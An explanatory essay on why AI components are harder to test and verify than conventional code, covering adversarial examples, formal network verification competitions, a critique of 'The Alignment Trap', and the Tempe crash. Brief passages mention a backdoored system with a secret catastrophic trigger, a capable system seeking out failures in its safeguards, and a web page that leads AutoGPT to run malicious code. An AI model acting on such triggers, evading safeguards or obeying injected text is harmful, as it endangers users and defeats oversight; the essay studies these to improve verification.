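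Routing nevertheless resembles an if statement more closely than a ReLU does. A ReLU's output changes gradually as its total passes through zero, but the model's output can jump when one expert's score overtakes another's, because the model swaps one block of weights for another.

The number of possible texts is larger still. A short email to the refund service is roughly 100 tokens long, and with 200,000 tokens to choose from, there are about 10^530 sequences of that length. Most are gibberish, but a customer can send gibberish, and the host program will pass it on.

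### The same inputs, grouped differently

Conventional software can have as many possible inputs as an AI component. If each pixel of a 28-by-28 image can take 256 values, there are 256^784 possible images, or about 10^1,888. A conventional program that reports "dark" when the average pixel value is below 100 has the same possible inputs as a neural network that identifies the digit in the image.

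Testing the conventional program is nevertheless easy. Its code shows that the answer depends only on the total and changes when the total reaches 78,400. A tester can try one image with a total just below 78,400 and one with a total just above it, check that the addition cannot overflow, and have good reason to trust the program's answers for other images.

Programmers usually write a branch for a reason that someone can state. Suppose the refund service refuses refunds on orders more than 30 days old. The line that compares the order's age with 30 puts day 31 and day 300 in the same group, and the shop's policy is the reason for grouping them. The programmer may have got the policy wrong, but anyone can check the code against the policy.

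Training puts a network's boundaries wherever they help reduce its error on the training examples, so no line of code explains why two emails fall on the same side of a boundary. *Symbolic Parallel Adaptive Importance Sampling for Probabilistic Program Analysis* (2020) describes a related problem for program analysis tools, which often save work by separating conditions that involve different inputs. In the refund service, for example, a tool can analyse the check on the order's age without considering the customer's country. A neural network's conditions tend to depend on all the inputs together, so they can't be separated this way.

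A tester may also group inputs differently from how the model has learned to group them. Ellis and colleagues describe an agent that appears to have learned to reach a goal square on a grid but has really learned to reach a green square. If the goal is green in every test, the agent passes them all. The tester would naturally put all the grids in one group, but passing these tests is little evidence of how the agent will behave when the goal is another colour.

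A tester cannot determine how many groups of inputs are needed by counting activation patterns. In the 20-unit network that Xu and colleagues studied, many of the 91 regions have a single predicted class throughout, so crossing from one region to the next may make no difference to the host program. The refund service, by contrast, accepts only 2,505 different answers from its language model, but one test per answer would still be weak evidence, because a vast number of emails can lead to the same answer for good or bad reasons.

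In one respect, a region of a ReLU network is easier to check than an execution path. The network's output is linear within a region, so if the region is bounded, the highest and lowest values occur at its corners. Xu and colleagues use this to check all the inputs in a region without running the network on each one. The output along an execution path need not be linear, because the instructions can compute almost anything.

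### Small changes that flip the answer

Testers cannot group inputs by similarity, because they cannot rely on a model to give similar inputs similar answers. The main evidence is adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model gives a wrong answer. Katz and colleagues cite this behaviour as a reason to want formal guarantees for networks in safety-critical systems. Ellis and colleagues note that ordinary sensor noise can also cause a model to make errors, without any attacker.

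Small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a model's output. Suppose a model computes a score by multiplying each of 784 pixel values, which run from 0 to 1, by a weight of either 0.05 or −0.05 and adding the results. Changing one pixel by 0.02 changes the score by only 0.001. But if an attacker changes every pixel by 0.02, always in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 784 × 0.001 = 0.784, which could easily carry it past the threshold for a different label.

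Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about √784 × 0.001 = 0.028, which is 28 times less. A tester who tries hundreds of random variations of an image may therefore see no change in the label, even though a harmful variation of the same size exists. Real networks have many layers, but a ReLU network is linear within each region, so small changes can add up there in the same way.

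Conventional programs can also change their answer abruptly. A customer who asks for a refund on day 31 gets a different reply from one who asks on day 30, but the shop chose this boundary and the code shows where it is. In a ReLU network, the scores change continuously from one region to the next, and the label changes where one score overtakes another. Testers have to search for this boundary because no one chose it or wrote it into the code.

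Testers can still group a neural network's inputs despite adversarial examples. For certain inputs to the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues proved that no change below a stated size would alter the advice, so the result for each of those inputs also holds for every input that close to it. Testers have to establish each group by some further argument, whereas in conventional code they could often read it from a branch.

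### Judging an output without a specification

Many AI components have no specification that a test oracle could use to judge an output. This is a case of what testers call the oracle problem.

The problem is mild for ACAS Xu. According to the face-lattice paper, the networks approximate a large lookup table that converts sensor measurements into advice, and engineers use them because the table needs too much memory. A tester can use the table as an oracle by comparing a network's advice with any of its entries, but this cannot reveal errors in the table itself.

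The usual oracle for an image of a handwritten digit is a person. People can recognise a 7, but nobody has written a definition of a 7 that covers every possible arrangement of pixels. Some arrangements are halfway between a 1 and a 7, and these may have no right answer.

The emails to the refund service are even harder to label. Suppose a customer writes that a kettle "leaks a bit, but I can live with it if you knock something off". One member of staff might choose a partial refund and another a replacement. If staff need a minute to judge each email, 10,000 test emails take about 167 hours, and having a second person check every label doubles the time. If the two people disagree about 5 per cent of the emails, the difference between a model scoring 97 per cent and one scoring 99 per cent may depend on whose labels the tester used. Free-text replies are harder still to judge, because there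 may be thousands of acceptable ways to write one.

A partial specification is often easier to write. Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that a network will always report no conflict if the other aircraft is far enough away. For the refund service, the host program can check that no refund exceeds the price paid. Testers can also compare the outputs for related inputs, a method called metamorphic testing. These checks catch some errors without anyone knowing the right answer, but an output can pass them all and still be wrong. A $20 refund on a $40 kettle, for example, is within the limit even if the customer deserved the full amount.

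Conventional software has an oracle problem too. Scientists, for example, write simulations because they don't know the result in advance. But a programmer has to decide on a rule to write the code, and a tester can at least examine it. Teams often train a model because nobody could write such a rule down.

### The argument of "The Alignment Trap"

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) uses this last observation to argue that machine learning can never be made perfectly safe. We use machine learning because we cannot list all the rules for a task. But Yao argues that we would need examples covering those rules completely to teach them to a model, and that we would need the list to produce those examples.

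The first step is often true, although ACAS Xu is an exception because its engineers had a table and wanted a smaller replacement. The second step leaves out people's ability to recognise a right answer without being able to state the rule behind it. For example, staff can label an email they have never seen before. Labelling still cannot achieve perfect safety, but for the familiar reason that staff can label only a sample of all possible emails.

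Yao also argues that the work needed to verify a system grows exponentially with its capability. The paper illustrates this with a schematic curve that is not based on measurements. The supporting theorem concerns a system built from a logical formula with m true-or-false variables. Each input assigns values to the variables, and the system acts safely if the formula is true for those values and unsafely if it is false. The system is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for all 2^m combinations of values. Deciding whether it is true for all of them is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast for every formula. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but this has not been proved, and even a proof would not by itself show that the work grows exponentially.

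The theorem does not show that making a given system more capable makes it exponentially harder to verify. Yao measures capability by expressiveness, and defines a system as having expressiveness m if it can reproduce any yes-or-no function on any m inputs. The proof, however, uses inputs that are m bits long. With m = 20, the definition concerns 20 inputs, while the proof concerns 2^20, or about a million. The logical problem is still hard despite this error, because even a modest network can compute a logical formula, and Katz and colleagues proved a similar result for ReLU networks. But that difficulty comes from the structure of the problem.

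Another assumption is that only the worst case counts. Yao defends it by arguing that a highly capable system may seek out the rare situations in which its safeguards fail. This is a reason to worry about the worst input to a given network, whereas the theorem is about the worst network. It implies that some networks would defeat any known method of verification, but not that training produces such networks. Researchers have fully verified some properties of real networks, as the ACAS Xu results show.

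Yao extends the result to systems that may fail occasionally, and argues that a tolerance of one failure in a billion falls "squarely within this intractable region" for any sufficiently complex system. The proof does not support this, because it applies only when the tolerated failure rate is below 2^−m, a limit that shrinks as the input length m grows. One in a billion is below that limit only for inputs of at most 29 bits. There are about 537 million 29-bit inputs, and a computer that runs a million tests per second could try them all in nine minutes.

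Another theorem uses a system in which a secret key determines when it behaves catastrophically. Yao argues that verifying such a system would require breaking the cryptography. But this system misbehaves on about half of all inputs, so a set of ten random tests would miss the fault only about once in 1,024 times, as long as the tester can recognise a catastrophe.

A rarer trigger would be much harder to find. Yao makes the sounder point that, for any finite set of tests that omits some input, a system could pass every test and still fail on that input. This is also true of conventional programs, since a programmer can add a branch that misbehaves only when an email contains one particular 40-character string. A reviewer can find that branch by reading the code, but in a trained model the same behaviour could be spread over millions of weights, so there would be no single line for the reviewer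 to find.

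## What proof can cover without running every case

A test shows what a program does with one input, but a proof can cover trillions of inputs at once. Suppose the refund service caps its payments with a single if-else statement. If the amount from the language model is more than the price, the customer gets the price. Otherwise, the customer gets the amount. There are 501 possible amounts and, if the price is a 32-bit whole number, about 4.3 billion possible prices, which makes about 2.2 trillion pairs. A proof only has to consider the two branches. In the first, the refund equals the price. In the second, it equals the amount, which is no more than the price. So the shop never refunds more than the customer paid.

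Symbolic execution, the method KLEE uses to find feasible paths, can produce this proof automatically. For a given path, the solver searches for an amount a and a price p that would take that path and break the rule. When a > p, the refund is p, so breaking the rule would require p > p. That is impossible, so every input that takes this path obeys the rule.

### Merging paths, loops and states

Symbolic execution still handles paths one at a time, so a program with 100 independent if-else statements in sequence could need 2^100 checks. Abstraction reduces the work by merging paths and summarizing only what they have in common. Suppose each of the 100 statements adds either 0 or 1 to a counter that starts at 0. An analysis that keeps only the counter's range covers all 2^100 paths in 100 steps. The range is 0 to 1 after the first statement, 0 to 2 after the second and 0 to 100 after the last.

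The summary may leave out something the proof needs. Suppose one side of a branch sets a to 0 and b to 1, while the other sets a to 1 and b to 0. The sum is always 1, but the merged summary records only that each variable is between 0 and 1, so the analysis puts the sum between 0 and 2. If the specification requires a sum of 1, the tool raises a false alarm. Such a tool is sound, meaning it never approves a program that breaks the property, but incomplete, because it fails to approve some correct programs.

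Loops need another idea because they can create an unlimited number of paths. The greatest-common-divisor function from the path-counting experiments repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger. It turns 48 and 18 into 30 and 18, then 12 and 18, then 12 and 6, and finally 6 and 6, so the answer is 6. Any number that divides both a and b also divides a − b, and any number that divides both a − b and b also divides a, so subtraction never changes the greatest common divisor. A fact like this, which is true before the loop starts and stays true after every pass, is called a loop invariant. When the two numbers become equal, their greatest common divisor is that number, so the answer is right however many passes the loop has made. The loop must also stop, which it does for positive whole numbers because their sum falls with each pass and cannot fall forever.

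Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare built formal systems for proving programs correct in the late 1960s. Symons and Horner object that these proofs depended on inspiration, grew exponentially with the size of the theorem and could not be automated. Finding a good invariant is still often the hard part, but software can now check every step of a proof and find many simple invariants.

Model checking explores the states a system can reach instead of the sequences of events that lead to them. Kaner's office telephone had about 3.6 × 10^44 sequences of 74 events, but the crash depends on only two numbers: how many calls are on hold and how many leftover entries are in memory. With at most 10 calls on hold and 20 entries in total, there are at most 176 combinations. A model checker can start from an empty phone, add every combination that one more event can produce, and repeat until it finds nothing new.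 It would soon reach a state with 21 entries and could print the events that led there. This works only if the engineer includes leftover entries in the model. A model based on what the programmers believed about their phone would have left them out and passed.

Larger systems have too many states to list, so model checkers often use formulas to describe whole sets of states. For example, a circuit with 167 one-bit memory cells has 2^167, or about 1.9 × 10^50, states, and the formula "the first cell holds 0" describes half of them. According to Symons and Horner, engineers have used model checking on hardware circuits with at least 10^50 states. They also describe how a model checker found design errors in a control system meant to protect buildings in earthquakes. Some of those errors would have made the buildings less resistant to earthquakes.

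### A verified operating-system kernel

In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that the 8,700 lines of C code in seL4, a small operating-system kernel, behave as a mathematical specification requires for every input and every sequence of requests. A proof assistant, a program that checks each logical step, checked the whole proof. By Symons and Horner's formula, a program of this length would have 2^870, or about 10^262, paths.

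The team assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and about 600 lines of assembly code were correct. Later work extended the proof to the compiled machine code on some processors, which removed the need to trust the compiler there. As with any verification, the proof shows only that the code meets its specification, which could itself be wrong or incomplete.

### What no verification method can do

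In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Suppose someone had written such an algorithm. A programmer could then write a program D that reads the text of any program P and uses the algorithm to check whether P stops when given its own text as input. D loops forever if the answer is yes and stops if it is no. When D is given its own text, it stops exactly when the algorithm predicts that it won't, so the algorithm is wrong about at least one program.

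No tool can solve the halting problem, which is to decide for every program whether it eventually stops. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this result to every property of what a program computes, except properties that all programs have or that none have. The rule against refunding more than the price shows why. For any program Q, we can write a refund program that runs Q and then pays the customer a dollar more than the price. This program breaks the rule exactly when Q stops, so a tool that could judge every refund program could also solve the halting problem.

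These theorems rule out a method that always gives a correct answer for every program, but a proof for a particular program is still possible, as the refund cap and seL4 show. A practical tool can be sound and still finish if it sometimes returns "unknown". The theorems also assume unlimited memory. A deterministic computer with finite memory and no new input must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, so the question can be answered in principle, though this could take far longer than anyone could wait.

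### The argument from non-standard arithmetic

Symons and Horner offer a separate argument that is meant to hold even if someone could solve the halting problem. Here "model" has its meaning from logic, a structure in which a set of axioms is true. The numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on are a model of Robinson arithmetic, a short list of axioms for addition and multiplication. Other structures satisfy the same axioms, including some with elements beyond all the ordinary numbers. The Löwenheim-Skolem theorem implies that these axioms have models of every infinite size, so there are infinitely many models with different structures.

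The argument has six steps:

1. A program satisfies a specification only if every model of the specification has a structure-preserving map to some model of the program.
2. Almost all business and scientific software has to do arithmetic, so its specification includes at least Robinson arithmetic.
3. By the Löwenheim-Skolem theorem, the specification has infinitely many models with different structures.
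4. Programmers make mistakes, so nobody can assume that the required map exists. Someone has to check each model separately.
5. Each check takes at least some minimum time.
6. Infinitely many checks take infinite time, so nobody can finish verifying the program.

The fourth step is wrong because one proof can cover infinitely many models. Anything that follows from a set of axioms is true in every model of those axioms. For example, we can derive 2 + 2 = 4 from the axioms of Robinson arithmetic in a few lines, so it is true in the strange models as well as the ordinary one. The loop invariant likewise covered infinitely many pairs of numbers without a separate check for each.

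A reviewer of Symons and Horner's paper objected that specifications don't normally require non-standard models. They reply that nothing in principle stops a specification from requiring them. This is true, but a limit that applies only to such specifications would not affect a bank or a shop. Their other reply uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which provides a sentence G that the axioms can neither prove nor disprove. They add G to one copy of the axioms and its negation to another, repeat the process, and claim to obtain infinitely many different standard models. But G is true of the ordinary numbers, so adding its negation leaves only non-standard models.

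Their general conclusion is still correct, because Turing's and Rice's theorems already imply that no method can verify all software. But they also conclude that the approaches they survey work only for small systems, nominally those with fewer than ten two-way branches. The circuits with 10^50 states that they cite are a counterexample.

### Bounding the output of a network

A feed-forward network always stops after a fixed number of operations, so the halting problem does not prevent verifying it in isolation. For a ReLU network, a program could in principle check the linear formula that applies under every activation pattern. The number of patterns makes this difficult, so practical tools try to cover many at once.

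Interval arithmetic passes a whole range of inputs through a network at once. For example, a network might compute y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), where x can be anything from 0 to 2. ReLU(x) then lies between 0 and 2. Since x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1. The smallest first term minus the largest second term is −1, and the largest first term minus the smallest second term is 2, so the analysis puts y between −1 and 2.

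This range is too wide because the two terms depend on the same x. The first can be 0 only when x is 0, and the second can be 1 only when x is 2. Splitting on the sign of x − 1 removes the problem:

- If x is at most 1, the second term is 0, so y = x, which lies between 0 and 1.
- If x is at least 1, then y = x − (x − 1) = 1.

Together, the two cases prove that y lies between 0 and 1, for infinitely many values of x.

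Better bounds can sometimes avoid the split. For x between 0 and 2, ReLU(x − 1) lies between x − 1 and x/2. So y is at least x − x/2 = x/2 ≥ 0 and at most x − (x − 1) = 1. This is a small example of linear bound propagation, which carries straight-line upper and lower bounds through a network layer by layer. α,β-CROWN, a leading verification tool, adjusts the slopes of these lines to tighten the result.

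When the bounds are still too loose, tools use branch-and-bound. They split the problem in two, usually by the sign of one unit's total or by cutting an input range in half, and compute new bounds for each part. They discard any part where the bounds prove the property and split the rest again. If the signs of 30 units are uncertain and no part can be discarded early, there are 2^30 parts, or about 1.07 billion. At 1,000 parts per second, checking them takes about 12 days, and each additional uncertain unit doubles the time. The number of parts can thus grow exponentially, as the number of paths does in path testing, although good bounds can often settle a problem after a few splits.

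Many units never change sign within a small range of inputs, so they don't need to be split into separate cases. The amount of work therefore depends on how the network is built as well as on the function it computes. A tool called Relusplitter produces harder test problems by rewriting a network so that more units can switch on or off, while the network still computes the same function.

### Why some networks are hard for every known method

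Katz and colleagues' 2017 Reluplex paper extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, to handle ReLUs and split them into cases only when necessary. It also showed that deciding whether some input in a given range breaks a property of a ReLU network is NP-complete. Running the network is a quick way to confirm such an input, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Proving that no such input exists is the opposite problem, which is coNP-complete, like the logical problem in Yao's theorem.

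A network can encode a logical puzzle. Suppose one of the puzzle's conditions is "x1 is true, or x2 is false, or x3 is true", with 1 for true and 0 for false. The unit ReLU(x2 − x1 − x3) outputs 1 when the condition fails and 0 otherwise. A network with one such unit per condition can add up the failures, and two more units per variable can detect any value strictly between 0 and 1. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input produces no failures and no in-between values. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

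Like Yao's theorem, this result concerns the worst case, so the practical question is how well tools do on trained networks.

### Results on networks in isolation

An annual competition called VNN-COMP compares verification tools on the same problems and equal-cost hardware. It had 8 teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). α,β-CROWN came first of 13 tools in the July 2026 edition, which had 3,618 problems in 30 groups (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

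The following table shows the range of problems in 2026. Parameters are a network's weights and constants.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Property to prove | Time limit per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | Same label throughout a box of inputs | 20 seconds |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Stated limits on the advice in a range of encounters | 116 seconds |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Same label after a change of up to 1/255 in each pixel value | 100 seconds |
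| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | Same label after small pixel changes | 100 seconds |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | Same label after changes to between one and all of the pixels | 20 minutes on average |

The original ACAS Xu proofs took from seconds to days, and some attempts never finished, so a time limit of about two minutes reflects progress. The size of the largest network is a less reliable measure of progress, because a change to one pixel of an image is far easier to analyse than a change to all of them, even in a network with 138 million parameters.

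The share of competition problems that a tool solves is a poor estimate of its success on networks in general, because people who propose problems often remove the easy ones. The vision-transformer problems, for example, leave out images that a simple method can verify and images for which an attack quickly finds a wrong answer.

A better measure comes from six image classifiers in the 2026 competition, which their developers had trained to make proofs easier. Before the competition, α,β-CROWN attempted 10,000 proofs for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per proof. It ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000, or about 5 per cent, though on one network it was 14 per cent. These timeouts alone would take about 35 days of computing if run one after another. In the other 95 per cent, the tool reached an answer, but not always a proof, because a network may really change its label.

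One of the six networks labels 83.5 per cent of its test images correctly. For 66 per cent of the images, the tool proved that the label is correct and stays correct if each pixel value changes by at most 2/255. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in all, and each value has up to five possible settings within that limit. The proof for a single image therefore covers up to 5^3,072, or about 10^2,147, versions of it, which is far too many to test individually.

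But the proof covers only slightly altered copies of one test image, out of 256^3,072, or about 10^7,398, possible images of this size. It does not cover a photograph of a different dog. Engineers can conclude that about 66 per cent of new photographs would also have provable labels only if they treat the test images as a random sample, which is statistical reasoning again. Training a network to withstand larger changes also lowers its accuracy. A network of the same design trained for changes of up to 8/255 labels only 57 per cent of the original images correctly.

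Verification tools can contain bugs too. The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, but its organisers often don't know the correct answer in advance. They can refute a false claim of safety only if somebody finds an input that breaks the property. Ladner and colleagues therefore include problems with known answers, based on logical puzzles like the one above, and others with hidden counterexamples that standard searches tend to miss.

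The soundness of verifiers matters more now that AI systems can write them. Vibecheck's developers built their verifier in two months with Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8, and it came second in the 2026 competition. Its high score shows that it is capable but doesn't prove that its code is sound. SobolBox, another entrant, searches for the highest and lowest outputs by sampling and may report a property as proved when it finds no violation. Its developer acknowledges that such results are unsound, so they are closer to test results than to proofs.

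### Networks that control machines

When a network controls a machine, a proof has to account for the feedback loop between them. A tool starts with a box of possible states, bounds the commands the network could give, then bounds the states those commands could lead to, and repeats. Each step can make the box wider than necessary. If each step added an extra 2 per cent to the width, 50 steps would multiply it by 2.7 and 500 steps by about 20,000.

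A friendly competition called ARCH-COMP tests tools on such systems. It used the same 12 tasks in 2025 and 2026, with five tools in the first year (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, 2025) and four in the second. The latest results, in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), show that the tools' answers barely changed in a year, although one tool became several times faster on some tasks. The table shows selected 2026 results for the three tools that attempted the most tasks.

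| Task | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance behind a braking car | Proved, 3 seconds | Proved, 3 seconds | Proved, 0.5 seconds |
| Bring a quadrotor to a set height | Proved, 33 seconds | Proved, 58 minutes | Unknown |
| Keep a double pendulum within wide limits | Unknown | Proved, 67 seconds | Proved, 14 minutes |
| Keep an aeroplane within set limits | Disproved | Disproved | Disproved |
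| Steer a robot, ordinary training | Proved, 412 seconds | Proved, 135 seconds | Unknown |
| Steer a robot, training on sets of states | Proved, 2 seconds | Proved, 22 seconds | Proved, 8 seconds |
| Balance a pole on a cart | Proved for a smaller starting box | Unknown | No result |
| Dock a spacecraft within a speed limit | Unknown | No result | Unknown |

A "disproved" result is useful too, because it comes with a starting state from which the controller fails. The way a network is trained can make it much easier to verify. Both robot controllers have two hidden layers of 64 units, but CORA took about 180 times as long on the one with ordinary training.

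The guarantees are narrow. In the car task, the car in front starts at 32 to 32.2 metres per second, the car behind starts at 30 to 30.2, and the proof covers five seconds of one braking manoeuvre. The pole controller acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, or 500 steps. CORA succeeded only after the starting range of each of the four state variables was cut to 40 per cent of its intended width, so the proof covers about 2.6 per cent (0.4^4) of the intended starting region. All the controllers are also small, with at most a thousand units and five hidden layers.

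A proof also depends on the equations that describe the machine. In a single-pendulum task, three of four tools modeled the neural network controller as updating its command at fixed intervals and proved that it works. The fourth, immrax, modeled continuous updates and found that the same controller fails. Each result can be correct for its own model, so an engineer still has to find out which model matches the real pendulum.

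### From real numbers to running code

Most network proofs treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. In the small network above, y is exactly 1 for every x of at least 1. But when x = 100,000,000, a computer using 32-bit floating-point numbers rounds x − 1 to 100,000,000 and returns 0. Rounding errors in ordinary use are usually much smaller, but they can matter when a network's output is close to a limit.

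Until 2026, VNN-COMP, a competition for tools that verify neural networks, allowed a small tolerance when checking counterexamples, so one tool could prove a property while another got credit for disproving it. The organisers now run each proposed counterexample in a fixed version of standard software and require the input to meet the specification exactly. If the output breaks the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result doesn't count against tools that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline answers can still depend on how the computer runs the network. Some tools, such as PyRAT, are designed to account for rounding when they run on an ordinary processor.

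Another approach is to verify the code that runs the network. *NeuroCodeBench* (Manino, Sá Menezes and colleagues, 2023) tested six leading verifiers for conventional software on 607 properties of neural-network code written in C, with a limit of 900 seconds each. All six returned many wrong answers compared with the number of right ones. A likely reason is that they only partly supported C's standard mathematical functions, such as exponentials. About half of the "unknown" answers occurred because the verifiers ran out of time on larger networks.

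For one group of networks, exhaustive testing provided the correct answers. Each network takes a single 32-bit input between −2 and 3, which has only about 2.15 billion possible values, so the researchers ran them all. The largest network has 1,024 ReLU units and therefore 2^1,024 conceivable activation patterns, but with so few possible inputs, the researchers could check every case in the running code, including the effects of rounding.

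These results are from 2023, so current software verifiers may do better. Manino has since contributed the logical-puzzle problems to VNN-COMP. These problems test whether specialised network verifiers give correct answers, but don't cover the C code in which a network may eventually run.

### Properties that nobody can write down

Most current proofs show either that small changes to a particular input don't change the label, which is called local robustness, or that the output stays within limits for a stated range of inputs. Tools can also prove monotonicity, for example that a network never predicts a longer life for a more worn aircraft part. The 2026 competition introduced a richer specification language that can express comparisons between two networks or two runs of the same network. A few problems cover a controller's entire bounded set of states, but these have only two to six state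 variables.

Writing such a specification takes work even when the goal is clear. Fink, Adiego and colleagues describe a process in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* in which a safety engineer states a requirement, a control engineer makes it concrete, and a specialist in formal methods translates it into logic. This process works well for "The temperature must never go above 60°C" but not for "The camera image shows a pedestrian", because nobody has a formula for all the images that show one.

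Researchers sometimes replace the real requirement with one they can write down. One group of VNN-COMP problems concerns slight movements of an indoor camera, some as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Another uses a second network to generate road images from five numbers, so the tool has to search five dimensions instead of thousands. The resulting proof covers the images that the generator can produce, but it does not establish whether a real camera would produce similar ones.

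Text raises the same problem. The sentence classifiers in VNN-COMP work on the output of a separate language model, which turns each sentence into a list of numbers. For each test sentence, the researchers generated reworded versions, converted them all to numbers and drew the smallest box that contained them. A proof shows that the classifier gives the same label everywhere in the box. It doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers, and a new rewording could fall outside the box. Some points inside the box might correspond to sentences with a different meaning.

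For the refund service, an engineer might want to prove that harmless rewording never changes the label. If each of 100 words in an email had five acceptable options, there would be 5^100 versions (about 8 × 10^69), so a proof would be far more informative than any feasible number of tests. But a language model with 100 billion parameters is more than a million times larger than the vision transformers in the competition, which their proposers made shallow and narrow to keep verification feasible. Even with a faster verifier, the engineer would still have to define harmless rewording, and the proof would not show that the original label was right. The proof about the refund cap avoids these difficulties because it holds for any amount the model returns.

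## What changes when a model's output steers conventional code

The refund cap is easy to prove correct because it is one if-else statement that limits whatever amount the model returns. The rest of the host program depends more heavily on the model, because the label determines which code runs next. The model also depends on the host program, which records what it has done and includes part of that record in the next prompt, the text it sends to the model. A fault in conventional code can therefore cause even a good model to give a bad answer.

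Suppose a customer gets a $20 refund on a $40 kettle and writes again a week later. If the host program leaves the first refund out of the new prompt, the model may reasonably choose a full refund. The cap allows this because $40 does not exceed the price, so the shop has now refunded $60 in total. The cap worked as the engineer proved it would for each payment. The faults were the missing information in the prompt and a specification that limited each payment instead of the total.

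### Testing every answer the model can give

Engineers can test the host program without the model by replacing the model with a stub, a few lines of code that return whatever answer the tester chooses. The refund service accepts only 2,505 answers, so a tester can choose one order, run the host program on every answer and check each result. At 100 tests per second, this takes 25 seconds. If the code that runs after the model call doesn't read the email again, the results hold for every email a customer could send about that order, because the email can affect that code only through one of the 2,505 answers.

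Most of these answers make no sense. For a $40 kettle, a full refund should come with the amount 40, a partial refund with an amount from 1 to 39, and each of the other three labels with 0. That makes 1 + 39 + 3 = 43 sensible answers. The stub can produce all of the other 2,462, but a team that tests only with real emails and a good model will see few of them and may never learn whether the code pays out $300 alongside a refusal.

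The results hold for one order in one state. If prices are whole dollars from 1 to 500, covering them all takes 500 × 2,505 = 1,252,500 tests, or about three and a half hours. None of these tests is evidence that the model picks the right answer for a given email.

### Several calls in a row

If a customer sends three emails about the same order, the model can give 2,505^3, or about 1.6 × 10^10, sequences of answers. Testing them all at 100 per second would take about five years. With a fourth email, it would take about 12,500 years.

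The team can avoid most of this work by looking at what the host program stores. If it stores only the total refunded so far, from 0 to 40 dollars, and whether it has sent a replacement, it has 41 × 2 = 82 possible states for this order. Testing every answer from every state takes 82 × 2,505 = 205,410 tests, or about 34 minutes, and covers any number of emails. As with Kaner's office telephone, this works only if the list of states is complete.

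If the model also writes a free-text reply of 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 200,000, there are about 10^1,060 possible replies. This barely complicates testing the host program if it only forwards the text to the customer, because it does much the same thing with every reply. But if the program searches the text for a phrase such as "refund approved", or runs it as a command, the wording can change what happens next.

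*Are LLMs Correctly Integrated into Software Systems?* (Shao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes an extreme case in AutoGPT, a program that runs commands written by a language model. An attacker asks AutoGPT to summarise a web page, and the page's text leads it to run malicious code without any check.

Whether a team can enumerate a model's possible outputs depends on the width of the interface, which is the number of different outputs that the host program's code can distinguish. For example, if a payment tool takes an eight-digit account number and one of 501 amounts, the model can call it in about 5 × 10^10 ways. If the tool instead lets the model choose between the customer's original card and store credit, with the same 501 amounts, there are only 1,002 possible calls, and a tester can run them all. The second version also prevents the model from sending money to a stranger.

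### The Tempe crash

Even a narrow interface can cause trouble when outputs arrive one after another. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's perception system served as an AI component, using sensor data to label each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or other. Another part of the software used the label and the object's earlier positions, called its tracking history, to predict where the object would go.

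The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash. According to its *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software discarded an object's tracking history whenever the object's label changed, then predicted its path from the new label alone. An object labelled "other" had no assumed goal, so the software treated it as stationary. The software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane. The table shows what happened as the car approached at about 45 miles per hour.

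| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's path |

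At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around what it treated as a stationary object. It dropped this plan when the label changed back to a moving bicycle, according to *Blind Spot*, a summary of the crash from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The NTSB found in its final report that the software identified an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact.

The software then held off braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to keep the system's false alarms from making the car brake hard for no reason. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if doing so could avoid the collision entirely. Otherwise it was designed to sound a warning and slow down gradually. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

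The car could have stopped in time if it had braked earlier. Its software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared and increase the braking by up to 5 metres per second squared each second. Within those limits, a car travelling at 45 miles per hour needs about 42 metres to stop. Based on the recorded speeds, the woman was about 110 metres away when radar first detected her, about 48 metres away 2.5 seconds before impact and about 28 metres away 1.5 seconds before impact. A correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact could therefore still have prevented the collision, if we ignore any lag in the brakes.

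Testing the parts separately could easily miss this fault, which arose because the label kept changing as the woman walked. A test of the perception system compares each label with the right one, and "bicycle" is close to right for a person pushing a bicycle. A test of the path prediction might use an object with a constant label, so the software would never discard its history.

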